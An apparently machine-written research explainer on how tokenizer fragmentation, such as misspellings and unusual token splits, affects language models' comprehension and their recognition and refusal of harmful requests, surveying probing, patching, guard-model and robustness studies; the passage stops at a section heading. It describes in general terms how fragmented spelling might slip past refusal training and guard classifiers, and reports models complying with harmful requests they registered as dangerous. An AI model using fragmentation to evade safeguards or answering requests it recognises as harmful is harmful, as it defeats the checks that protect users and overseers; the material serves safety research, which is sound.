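# How tokenizer fragmentation affects a language model's recognition of harmful requests

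## Tokens, hidden states and the steps from reading a request to refusing it

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often a word or part of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and passes each one to the model as a number. Common words usually have their own token. A typing error or an odd spelling can break such a word into several smaller tokens, a combination that may rarely appear in the text the model learned from. Fragmentation means that a word is turned into more tokens than usual, or into different ones.

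Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and many also run a second program that screens users' messages. Both safeguards work on tokens. If the tokenizer splits the words of a dangerous request into fragments, the model may fail to recognize their meaning. It may also recognize the meaning but not the danger, or recognize both and answer anyway. Someone who sees only the model's response can't distinguish between the last two cases.

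### How byte-pair encoding cuts up a word

The usual method of tokenization is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data-compression algorithm. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it for translation systems in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. At the time, those systems typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle anything outside it. Training a BPE tokenizer starts from single characters. The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Each round adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the designer only has to choose how many rounds to run. Most current tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can encode any input. Each plain English letter is one byte.

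Sennrich and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The version here omits their end-of-word marker and breaks ties by choosing the pair that comes first. The pair l+o occurs twice, so it becomes "lo". Next, "lo" and "w" merge into "low". After that, e+r is the only pair that occurs more than once, so it becomes "er". If training stops there and the alphabet takes up tokens 1 to 26, "lo" is token 27, "low" is 28 and "er" is 29.

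Encoding a new word replays the merges in the order in which the tokenizer learned them:

| Merge | "lower" | "lpwer" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | l, o, w, e, r | l, p, w, e, r |
| l + o | lo, w, e, r | l, p, w, e, r |
| lo + w | low, e, r | l, p, w, e, r |
| e + r | low, er | l, p, w, er |

"Lower" was not among the four training words, yet it comes out as two sensible pieces, which is what the method is for. The misspelling fares worse. Without the o, neither of the first two merges applies, and the model receives 12, 16, 23, 29 where it would have received 28, 29. Nothing in those numbers records that 12, 16 and 23 look almost like 28 on paper. (Byte-level models, which take raw bytes as input, have no merges to break.)

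Token-edit distance measures the disturbance as the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. In the toy example, one wrong letter gives a distance of three, because "low" is replaced with "l", and "p" and "w" are inserted. Real tokenizers behave similarly. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested five tokenizer families on text with about a tenth of its characters or words corrupted. Each changed character caused 2.7 to 3.7 token edits, while each deleted word caused only 1.0 to 1.7.

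However, a large token-edit distance does not necessarily mean a large loss of meaning. Tao and colleagues found that, at equal token-edit distance, a word-level edit shifted a model's representation of the text about three times as far as a character-level edit. Which tokens appear matters as well as how many. *LiteToken* (2026), which proposes removing little-used tokens from BPE vocabularies, gives the example of "assembly", which is normally one token. Typed with an extra s, it becomes two tokens, and the second, "sembly", is so rare that some models may handle it poorly.

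### Changed spelling and changed segmentation

The sequence [l, p, w, er] is the toy tokenizer's correct output for the text "lpwer". Researchers call the sequence that a tokenizer normally produces for a text its canonical tokenization. The vocabulary usually permits other sequences that decode to exactly the same text, called non-canonical tokenizations. For example, "lower", spelled correctly, could also be encoded as [lo, w, er] or as five single letters. *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* (2018) gives the example sentence "The exoskeleton is greater". The canonical tokenization might split "exoskeleton" into "ex", "os", "kel" and "eton" and "greater" into "great" and "er", but the same vocabulary could also split "greater" into "gr", "eat" and "er", or spell the whole sentence one letter at a time.

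A word can therefore fragment because its spelling changes and the tokenizer splits the new text differently, or because the text stays the same and only the token boundaries move. Typing errors, scanning errors and deliberate misspellings all change the spelling, and any user can produce them. A BPE tokenizer always returns the same canonical sequence for the same text, so moving only the boundaries requires direct access to the token IDs that go into the model, which users of an ordinary chat window don't have.

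Changing only the token boundaries isolates the effect of segmentation. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) relies on this. Every version decodes to the same string, so any difference in the model's output comes from segmentation. A misspelling changes both the letters and the tokens, so it is unclear which change caused a worse answer.

The number of possible segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the string. A string of n characters has n−1 gaps between neighbours, and each gap either is or is not a token boundary, so there are 2^(n−1) segmentations. *PBoS* (2020), a paper on building representations of words from their parts, states this count as a proposition. A seven-letter word such as "biscuit" has 64 segmentations. The formula gives an upper limit for a tokenizer, because every piece must also be in the vocabulary.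 The toy tokenizer allows only 6 of the 16 segmentations of "lower". Real vocabularies come closer to the limit. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" under the vocabulary of Llama 2, a model from Meta. Six letters would allow at most 32, so the count presumably includes the space marker that Llama 2 puts in front of a word, which makes seven symbols. The paper's own abstract has more than 10^267 tokenizations.

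Training normally uses only one of these segmentations, the canonical one. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that a model still assigns every other sequence some probability, typically a small one, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities never returns zero. For "Tokens", Geh and colleagues found almost all of the probability on the canonical version. They also found exceptions, some in good English. Google's Gemma gave "tongue" + "less" a probability of 0.518 and the canonical split of "tongueless", which cuts across the word "tongue", only 0.474. Some developers deliberately train on several segmentations. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) cites BPE-dropout, which skips merges at random during training so that the model gets used to varied boundaries. For most models, however, a non-canonical sequence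 puts familiar tokens in an order that did not appear in training.

### From token numbers to hidden states

Each token number picks out one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama 2 model), and it is what the network computes with. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. After each layer the model holds one updated list, or vector, for every token position: the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, write the work of a layer as an addition. In simplified notation:

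h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of that layer's attention, and m(ℓ) is the output of its feed-forward block, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The last layer's output is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position in a chat model, it computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP applies the same calculation to every position separately. The pieces of a split word sit at different positions, so only attention can bring them together. Models do this routinely, in a process called detokenization. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studies it by feeding in words such as "table" once whole and once as "ta" and "ble".

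After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Mechanically, a refusal is a high score for words like "Sorry" at the start of the answer.

Researchers test what information can be read from a model's hidden states by training small classifiers, called probes, on hidden states with labels such as harmful and harmless. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies the numbers in the hidden state by learned weights, adds them up with a constant, and turns the total into a prediction. If a probe classifies new examples accurately, the information can be read from the hidden state, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. Barez and colleagues warn that the information may be left over from earlier processing, and that the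 probe may have learned something that only correlates with the property, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. One precaution is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's, to correct for the probe's ability to memorise labels.

A probe's failure to find information is also weak evidence that the hidden states lack it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes, across several languages. The hidden states therefore contained structure that the linear probes partly missed.

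Activation patching gets closer to causes. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, a source and a target, copies one internal activation from the source run into the same place in the target run, lets the target run finish, and measures how far the result has moved towards the source. A common score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

(patched result − target result) / (source result − target result)

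A patching score of zero means that the patch had no effect, and a score of one means that the target run now behaves like the source run. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when "lower" is tokenized as [low, er] but incorrectly when it is split into five letters. If copying the hidden state at the end of the word from the correct run into the incorrect one restores the correct answer, that state carried information the incorrect run lacked. If nothing changes, the conclusion is less firm, because the patch may have missed the right layer or position, or the answer may depend on several states at once.

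### Where recognition can fail

Saying that a model "recognised" a harmful request conflates several steps. The model has to work out what the words ask for, its hidden states have to represent the request as harmful, and that representation has to lead to a refusal. Behavioural tests do not separate these steps. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model giving a harmful answer may have missed the harm, or may have registered it and answered anyway.

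Experiments by Weng and colleagues give good reason to treat recognising harm and refusing as separate steps. They compared 18 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a version further trained as an assistant. Linear probes could already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base models, and the later training brought no systematic improvement. In all 18 pairs, however, it increased how much more strongly the MLPs pushed the hidden state towards refusal words on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of that extra push before the later training and 64% after it. The hidden state gained information about harmfulness mostly through attention in the early layers. Models also put split words back together in those layers, so reassembling a word incorrectly could in principle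 weaken the harmfulness signal where it first forms. These results suggest that hypothesis, but Weng and colleagues did not test it on fragmented text.

Other studies find the same separation with different methods. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by harmfulness, and that harmful requests the model went on to answer lie near the other harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, the states cluster by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. Researchers derive a "harmfulness direction" and a "refusal direction" from such clusters. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), which tracks the "verbalized thoughts" of a medical model token by token, found a safety concern while the model was still reading in 11 of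 14 requests that it then refused, and in none of 20 harmless ones. The same concern was present in all six harmful requests that the model complied with. Six cases are few, but they are evidence against the idea that a model complies only when it fails to detect the harm. According to *HARC* (2026), adversarial prompts can suppress both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal before the model writes a word.

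For fragmented requests, the evidence that would locate a failure differs from step to step.

Comprehension is the easiest step to test, because harmless tasks will do. Researchers can compare a model's answers to the same question in clean and fragmented form, or ask it to restate the fragmented text and compare the result with the original. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 20 benchmarks with fragmented text in *Broken Tokens?*. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, kept an average of 93.4% of its performance under random non-canonical tokenization, and 90.8% when each character was its own token. This is strong evidence that the model generally understands fragmented text, but weaker evidence that it understands any particular word. On the Winograd benchmark, where the meaning of a pronoun can depend on a single word, random tokenization lowered the model's score by 16.8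 points. A failure of comprehension is also the least dangerous kind, because a model that cannot understand a request is unlikely to fulfil it, although a careless evaluation may count the resulting nonsense as compliance or refusal.

Showing that the harmfulness signal has failed is harder, because it requires both a fragmented request that the model demonstrably understands and a probe that classifies the request's hidden state as harmless. Even then, the probe may be wrong if it was trained only on normally spelled requests. Researchers can check this by training a second probe on fragmented requests. If that probe succeeds, the information is still there in a different form. Patching can then test causation. If researchers copy the harmfulness signal from the clean run into the fragmented run and the model refuses again, the loss of that signal explains the harmful answer. Researchers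 can also ask the model directly, as Zhao and colleagues did by asking after each request whether it could cause harm. They worded the question so that a model that recognizes the danger answers "Certainly", a word it would normally use to begin complying, so a habit of refusing would not produce that answer.

When the refusal step fails, these tests show an intact harmfulness signal but the model answers anyway, and the six medical requests seem to fit this pattern. Weng and colleagues use a measure that could detect such a case before the model produces the first word of its answer. They convert a hidden state into scores for the whole vocabulary, then compare the combined score of a set of refusal words with that of a set of compliance words. A low refusal score relative to the compliance score, together with a clear harmfulness signal, would suggest that the refusal step failed. Any such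 experiment also needs harmless requests with the same kind of fragmentation, because a model that refused everything misspelled would score perfectly on the harmful requests without recognising that they were harmful.

A guard model is a separate classifier, outside this chain, that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It has its own training and tokenizer, so the same misspelling may break a word into four tokens for the guard and two for the chat model, or the reverse. A comparison by Tao and colleagues of nine models that turn sentences into vectors shows how much the tokenizer can matter. When random characters were changed, the share of its quality on clean text that each model kept varied by 14.2% around the mean of the nine, but by only 5.6% within one group that shared a tokenizer. Guard and chat models can also disagree for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama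 Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, correctly classified 17.8% of one set of adversarial prompts, while a detector that used the hidden states of the chat model Qwen2 reached 75%.

A guard has failed through fragmentation if its label changes from unsafe to safe when only the spelling or segmentation of a request has changed. Whether the chat model behind it would have refused is a separate question. Testing the finished product, which includes both, cannot answer it, because testers never see the chat model's own response to a request that the guard blocks.

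## Behavioural experiments: changing the spelling and changing only the token boundaries

In a behavioural experiment, researchers change the input, leave the network's internals alone, and compare the new output with the old one. Nearly all such experiments on fragmentation use harmless material, such as school arithmetic, trivia and reading tests, so their results are evidence about comprehension.

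### Misspellings and the spread between models

Tao and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing the nine sentence-vector (embedding) models mentioned earlier and 18 language models. The language models range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Qwen3 (2025) and have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The team damaged English text by replacing characters at random, replacing them with neighbours on the keyboard, imitating the errors of scanning software (an "m" for an "rn"), or deleting whole words. A noise rate ε, from 0 to 0.5, set the share of characters or words affected.

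For the embedding models, quality means how well the similarity between two sentence vectors agrees with people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. Tao and colleagues fitted each model's decline with the formula

ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

where ρ(ε) is the quality at noise rate ε, k is the speed of the decline, and 1 − A is the share of quality that no amount of noise removes. For these models A came out at about 1, so k describes the whole curve. At a noise rate of one tenth, a k of 1.5 leaves about 86% of the quality and a k of 7 about half. When words went missing, all nine models had nearly the same k, between 1.41 and 1.57. When random characters changed, k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. Measured directly, the models kept 87 to 89% of their quality with a tenth of the words deleted, and 51 to 63% with a tenth of the characters replaced.

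The team measured the disagreement between models by dividing the standard deviation across models by their mean at each noise rate, then averaging the results. For the embedding models, the spread was 2.2% under word deletion and 14.2% under character replacement. For the language models, the team measured how far the noise shifted the predicted probabilities of the next token. The spread was again lower under word deletion (2.0%) than under character replacement (4.8%), though the difference was smaller. Keyboard slips, scanning errors and swapped letters, tested on eight of the language models, gave spreads between 4.6% and 5.5%.

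These percentages measure how much models differ from one another, so typing errors could heavily damage all of them even if the spread is small. The percentages do imply that one model's tolerance of typing errors is a poor guide to another's.

Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization. At equal noise rates, character noise caused 4 to 10 times the token-edit distance of word deletion. Part of that gap arises because a sentence has several times as many characters as words, so the same noise rate produces many more character edits than word deletions. Per edit, the ratio is nearer two or three.

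Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, the researchers kept the share of corrupted characters constant but grouped them into longer runs, so that fewer words were affected. Moving from single characters to runs of twelve halved the token-edit distance, from 0.73 to 0.36 per token, and the spread between the embedding models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. In the other, they trained three subword models and CANINE in the same way. CANINE reads single characters, so it has no larger tokens to break. When a tenth of the characters were replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its quality, while the subword models kept 49 to 55%. When words were deleted instead, all four models did about equally well.

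CANINE, which uses no subword tokens, still lost 30% of its quality, while the subword models lost 47% on average. This suggests that a good part of the loss from misspelling comes from the missing letters themselves, though the comparison is rough because CANINE differs from the other models in more than its tokenizer. Tao and colleagues treat token distance as only one strong cause among several, because word-level edits had a larger effect at equal distance.

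### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

Off-the-shelf models differ in training data, size and architecture as well as in tokenizer, so it is hard to attribute differences in their behaviour to the tokenizer. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, removed most of these differences by training 14 models that varied only in tokenizer. Each had about a billion parameters, and all shared the same architecture and mix of data. Any token that appeared in two vocabularies had the same starting values in both models. The test uses simple multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers rewrote each question with the errors and variations that real users produce, for about 5,000 items in all.

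The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

(accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on clean text

A model whose score falls from 80% to 68% has a relative drop of 0.15. The average drop over all types of change was 0.24, and individual tokenizers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27. Typing and scanning noise caused a drop of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. In Turkish, Llama 3.2's tokenizer split "gün sayısı" (number of days) into the fragments "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı" when the space was missing.

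TokenMonster, a tokenizer with only 32,000 tokens learned from English text alone, had the best score, 0.17. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency is the reason. Many tokenizers use unrelated tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, whereas TokenMonster limits such variants, so the same word reaches the model in fewer forms. ByT5's byte-level tokenizer averaged 0.22. It did very well on English spelling and grammar errors (0.04, against an average of 0.11) but hardly better than the rest on English typing noise (0.14 against 0.15).

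Text in decorative Unicode characters caused the largest losses, with an average drop of 0.53. The drop was only 0.11 for one tokenizer because it first converts such characters to plain letters.

Model size made little difference. The average drop was 0.26 at 300 million parameters, 0.26 at 1 billion and 0.22 at 7 billion. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more than scale for this kind of robustness, and they saw only modest gains in much larger commercial-grade models. However, their own models are base models, and the test only compares the probabilities of prewritten answers. Off-the-shelf tokenizers also differ in several respects, so the experiment shows that the choice of tokenizer matters but not which feature is responsible.

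### Ordinary typing errors in models from 2025 and 2026

Most of the models above are small or old by current standards. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, included two from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. They picked a tenth of the words in each question and, in each word, either replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or swapped two adjacent letters ("meltde"). The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks covering reading, common sense and arithmetic.

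| Model | Year | Clean text | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 2026 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 2026 | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2024 | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2024 | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

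Newer models perform better overall, but their performance does not drop noticeably less when words are broken. GPT-5.4's performance dropped more with its reasoning mode switched on, although the samples for the OpenAI models were small. Adding "um" or "you know", which lengthens a question without breaking any word, barely reduced the open models' performance.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to fragmentation and not to the longer input, but their direct test only weakly supports this. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with keyboard slips and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length. With swapped letters it scored 68.2%, higher than with the padding. A regression over 4,160 cases gives firmer support. Fragmentation predicted which correct answers would turn wrong, and predicted them even better once the team controlled for the number of tokens. But fragmentation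 and misspelling rise together in those data, so the regression can't separate their effects.

Using arithmetic is also a problem because a typing error can change the sum itself. When an error hit a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. A swap turns 48 into 84, and a person who read 84 would get the sum wrong too. Zhu and colleagues recognise this and note that no repair method could recover the original number from the altered text. Part of the loss in the table therefore comes from information the typing error destroyed, not from tokenization.

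The same consideration may explain an odd result from Zhu and colleagues. On Llama-3.3-70B, simulated scanning errors fragmented arithmetic problems more than swapped letters did, but accuracy was higher with scanning errors (91%) than with swaps (79%), compared with 95% on clean text. Zhu and colleagues infer that fragmentation lowers accuracy only when the model has rarely seen the fragments. Swapped digits would also produce a similar pattern. Neither kind of error lowered the model's score on yes/no questions about a passage, where few answers depend on a number.

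Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, were more careful to keep the questions answerable. Human annotators and a language model checked samples of the altered questions and found all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. The researchers grouped typos with extra spaces and split or merged words, took the most damaging change in the group on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, and averaged the losses. Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) lost 6.5 points, GPT-5 (2025, run with minimal reasoning) lost 9.3, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.4. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only about 2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

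Weaker models' scores can drop much further, even with far fewer errors. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) put single-character typos into 5% of the words of a language-understanding benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. But when 75% of the words were misspelled, GPT-4o mini fell only about six more points, to 68.8%. Its score would have fallen much further if it could not read misspelled words.

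Together, the figures suggest that capable models still understand most ordinary misspellings, and that their scores drop by a few points when the meaning survives. The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B, and the experiments included no current flagship models.

### Heavy noise and implicit denoising

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tried to stop students from pasting online exam questions into a chatbot. They inserted meaningless characters throughout the text, which split nearly every word into single letters. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the lightest version cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B in reasoning mode from 95.6% to 57.5%, and the heaviest cut it to 2.2%. The accuracy of DeepSeek's reasoning model fell much less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with the lightest version and 70.6% with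 the heaviest.

It is not obvious how a model reads such text. Zhuo and colleagues argue that it does so through "implicit denoising". In their account, as the input passes through the layers, the model comes to attend mainly to the real letters and recovers the meaning without stating a procedure. A model might instead follow a rule, spotting the pattern of the clutter and copying out the letters between.

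One of their reasons is that when the models wrote out a cleaned version of the problem, they wrote it in whole words, not letter by letter. This is weak evidence, because Zheng and colleagues found that language models produce normally tokenized text from almost any input. The effect of length is a better argument, since a rule that works on the first line should work equally well on the tenth. Under the lightest noise, however, Qwen3-30B with reasoning off fell from 43.4% to 5.2% when a long, irrelevant introduction preceded the problem. With clean text, the same introduction lowered its score by less than a point. The hidden states also drifted further from those of the clean text as the noisy passage went on.

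Writing out a cleaned version of the problem helped. Qwen3-30B with reasoning off attempted this in 67% of its answers and got about half of those right, compared with a third of the rest. Llama 3.1 70B attempted it in only 5% of its answers. So how well a model can recover words from noise and how often it writes out the cleaned text vary separately across models.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested splitting alone by giving the models clean problems with every character as its own token. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 82.8% to 69.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. For the large models, fragmentation alone was therefore a minor problem, and the added characters caused most of the difficulty.

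### The same text with other boundaries

Non-canonical tokenization requires direct access to the token IDs, so all the results here come from open models. Zheng and colleagues ran their 20 benchmarks on three instruction-tuned models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They split the canonical tokens at random into smaller valid pieces, or split the whole text into single characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* repeated the experiment on six tasks in 27 languages and included two models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept.

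| Model | Text | Random segmentation | One token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | English | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 languages | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 languages | 76.2% | 59.0% |

In the English results, the ranking by retention matches the ranking by ordinary ability. Size also helps a little. On multilingual reading questions, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost 14.6%, while the 14-billion-parameter version lost 10.8%.

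Retention overstates how well the weaker models cope, because it counts correct guesses. On the easier set of ARC, a school science test whose questions mostly have four options, OLMo-2 scored 85.4% normally and 36.4% when every character was a token, a retention of 43%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so OLMo-2 kept only about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Qwen-2.5 fell from 94.4% to 90.8% on the same questions, which is still far above chance. The conclusion that models can read text split into token sequences they have never seen still holds for the better models, but OLMo-2 understood very little on some tasks, even though its average was 62.0%.

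Finer splitting did more damage in both studies, but the number of tokens does not fully explain the loss. In the multilingual experiment, the researchers also selected non-canonical segmentations within 5% of the canonical length, and most of the loss remained. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from where the boundaries fall.

The two studies found different results about which tasks were affected most. Zheng and colleagues found that models did slightly better on questions they answered in their own words than on multiple choice, and suggested that a model benefits from the normally tokenized text it has just written. In the multilingual study, performance fell more on short-answer tasks.

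Models sometimes perform better with an unusual segmentation than with the canonical one they were trained on, so experiments that change token boundaries should look for gains in scores as well as drops. With single-character tokens, Llama-3.1-8B counted letters correctly in 73.5% of cases, against 66.5% with the canonical tokens, and its accuracy in describing what a piece of code does rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* also found programming problems that OLMo-2 solved only under a non-canonical segmentation.

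### Where the tolerance comes from

Models are normally trained only on canonical token sequences, so Zheng and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which tolerance of other sequences appears. They gave base models an instruction in single-character tokens and scored the spelling of each reply by the share of its words that were among the 10,000 most common in English. The base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 scored at most 0.317. Asked for a recipe, one began "I aam glade tio hear" and continued to misspell words. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and good answers, the replies were fluent. Later stages of training added comparatively little improvement.

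To find out which part of the fine-tuning was responsible, the team trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, several times over and changed one thing each time:

- Learning from the instructions as well as the answers, which is closer to ordinary pretraining, preserved the effect.
- So did replacing the usual chat format with a plain "Question" and "Answer".
- Running instruction and answer together with no markers at all destroyed it. The spelling score was 0.07, compared with 0.786 after normal fine-tuning.
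- Keeping the chat format but filling both turns with halves of one continuous text gave 0.181.

The model thus needed real instructions and answers, and a visible boundary between them. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that a base model continues a text in the same style, so if the text looks badly misspelled, it misspells too. A fine-tuned model has learned to write its own turn fluently, however the user's turn looks. On this account, fine-tuning changes what the model writes, but the model could already understand the text before fine-tuning.

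*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* followed OLMo-2 through its training and found a compatible pattern. The model's chance of solving a programming problem under non-canonical segmentation rose slowly during pretraining, then jumped with supervised fine-tuning. But its performance on normally tokenized problems jumped by a similar amount at the same time. Fine-tuning may just have made the model better at programming, so this result is weak evidence that it made the model more tolerant of non-canonical segmentation. The controlled changes made by Zheng and colleagues are stronger evidence.

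*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that deliberately training models on varied segmentations also makes them substantially more robust to non-canonical input. To study misspellings, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on noisy examples and tested it on judging whether film reviews were positive. With 30% of the characters replaced, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 55% for a version trained only on clean examples.

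A small amount of such training may not make a model more tolerant of unusual segmentation. In the multilingual study, training Qwen3-8B on up to 30 differently segmented copies of each English question raised its accuracy under random segmentation from 71.8% to 74.8%. But its accuracy under canonical segmentation also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, and the relative loss from random segmentation stayed at about 8.6%.

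### Knowing the word without knowing how it was spelled

If base models understand fragmented text but imitate it, they should be able to identify a fragmented word but mistake the fragmentation for bad spelling. Zheng and colleagues tested both predictions on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

In Word Repeat, the model receives a word in a non-canonical segmentation and has to repeat it, correcting any typos. For example, the input might be the tokens "b", "isc" and "uit", and the right answer is "biscuit". In Identifying Misspellings, the model receives two versions of a word and has to pick the misspelled one. One is a misspelling, such as "biscuti", in its canonical tokenization, and the other is the correct spelling in a non-canonical segmentation. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

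| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Word Repeat | Identifying Misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 90.8% | 48.2% |
| Instruction-tuned | 92.0% | 55.8% |

The base model repeated words almost as well as the fine-tuned model, which fits the idea that fine-tuning did not create the understanding. Given a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens and a misspelled word, neither model could reliably tell which was which.

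High scores on Word Repeat show that the model can recover a word's identity, but not that it understands the word. It could in principle string the letters of "b", "isc" and "uit" together without any idea of what a biscuit is. The evidence that it can also use the meaning comes from the benchmark results, because copying letters is not enough to answer science questions. The misspelling test is ambiguous too. A score near 50% could mean that odd segmentation looks like bad spelling to the model, or that an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is bad at answering questions about spelling in general.

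If the first reading is right, and a model perceives unusual token boundaries as typing errors, it presumably handles both in much the same way, by guessing the intended word from its pieces and the context. Results obtained by moving boundaries would then also be informative about misspellings, which are what users actually produce. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* reports measurements consistent with this. Over the course of pretraining, both typos and non-canonical segmentation displaced OLMo-2's hidden states less and less in every layer examined except the last.

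### What a benchmark score leaves open about harm

High retention is not reassuring, because it means that a competent model usually still understands a fragmented dangerous request well enough to help with it. It does not show whether the model still recognises the danger.

The benchmarks can't settle that, most obviously because they only test whether a model answers harmless questions correctly. A model that lost all ability to recognize harmful requests under fragmentation could have the same scores in every table above as a model that kept it.

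Benchmark questions can also often be answered without understanding every word. A question about photosynthesis mentions plants, light and leaves, and a reader who misses one of these can rely on the others. Zhu and colleagues measured how much this matters by adding irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems. Misspelling words in the part needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21.0 points. The same amount of misspelling in the irrelevant sentences lowered it by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. An average over ordinary questions, in which many words are dispensable, therefore understates the effect of damaging a necessary word.

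The risk in a request often depends on a single word. The question "Can my dog eat raisins?" looks harmless, but it needs a warning because raisins are poisonous to dogs. A model that failed to recognise "raisins" could still identify the topic as feeding a dog and write a fluent, friendly and wrong reply. Even after instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B failed to repeat about one word in twelve. An error rate that matters little on a trivia test is serious for a safeguard, which has to recognise the particular word that makes a request risky.

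Guessing the intended word also risks changing the meaning of the text. Zhu and colleagues built an automatic corrector that used only the misspelled text. It restored the original word 67 to 70% of the time, but the models that received the corrected text were no more accurate. They suggest that a fragment at least shows that something is wrong, whereas a confident wrong correction changes the meaning with no sign of an error. If a language model made such a correction internally, reading "raisins" as "radishes", it would lose one point on a benchmark, as it would for any other error. If the misread word determined whether the answer was dangerous, the model would have assessed a question the user didn't ask.

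## How early layers rebuild words from their pieces

Behavioural tests show that models can usually read fragmented words. Researchers have to intervene inside the network to find out where it joins a word's pieces (detokenization) and why this fails for some words.

Busigin and Pinter give the most detailed account. They worked mainly on Llama 2 7B and artificially split 8,933 English words that are single tokens in its vocabulary. They used the hidden state of the whole word as the reference for what the model should reach when it gets the pieces.

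### Canonicity and the two splits of "advanced"

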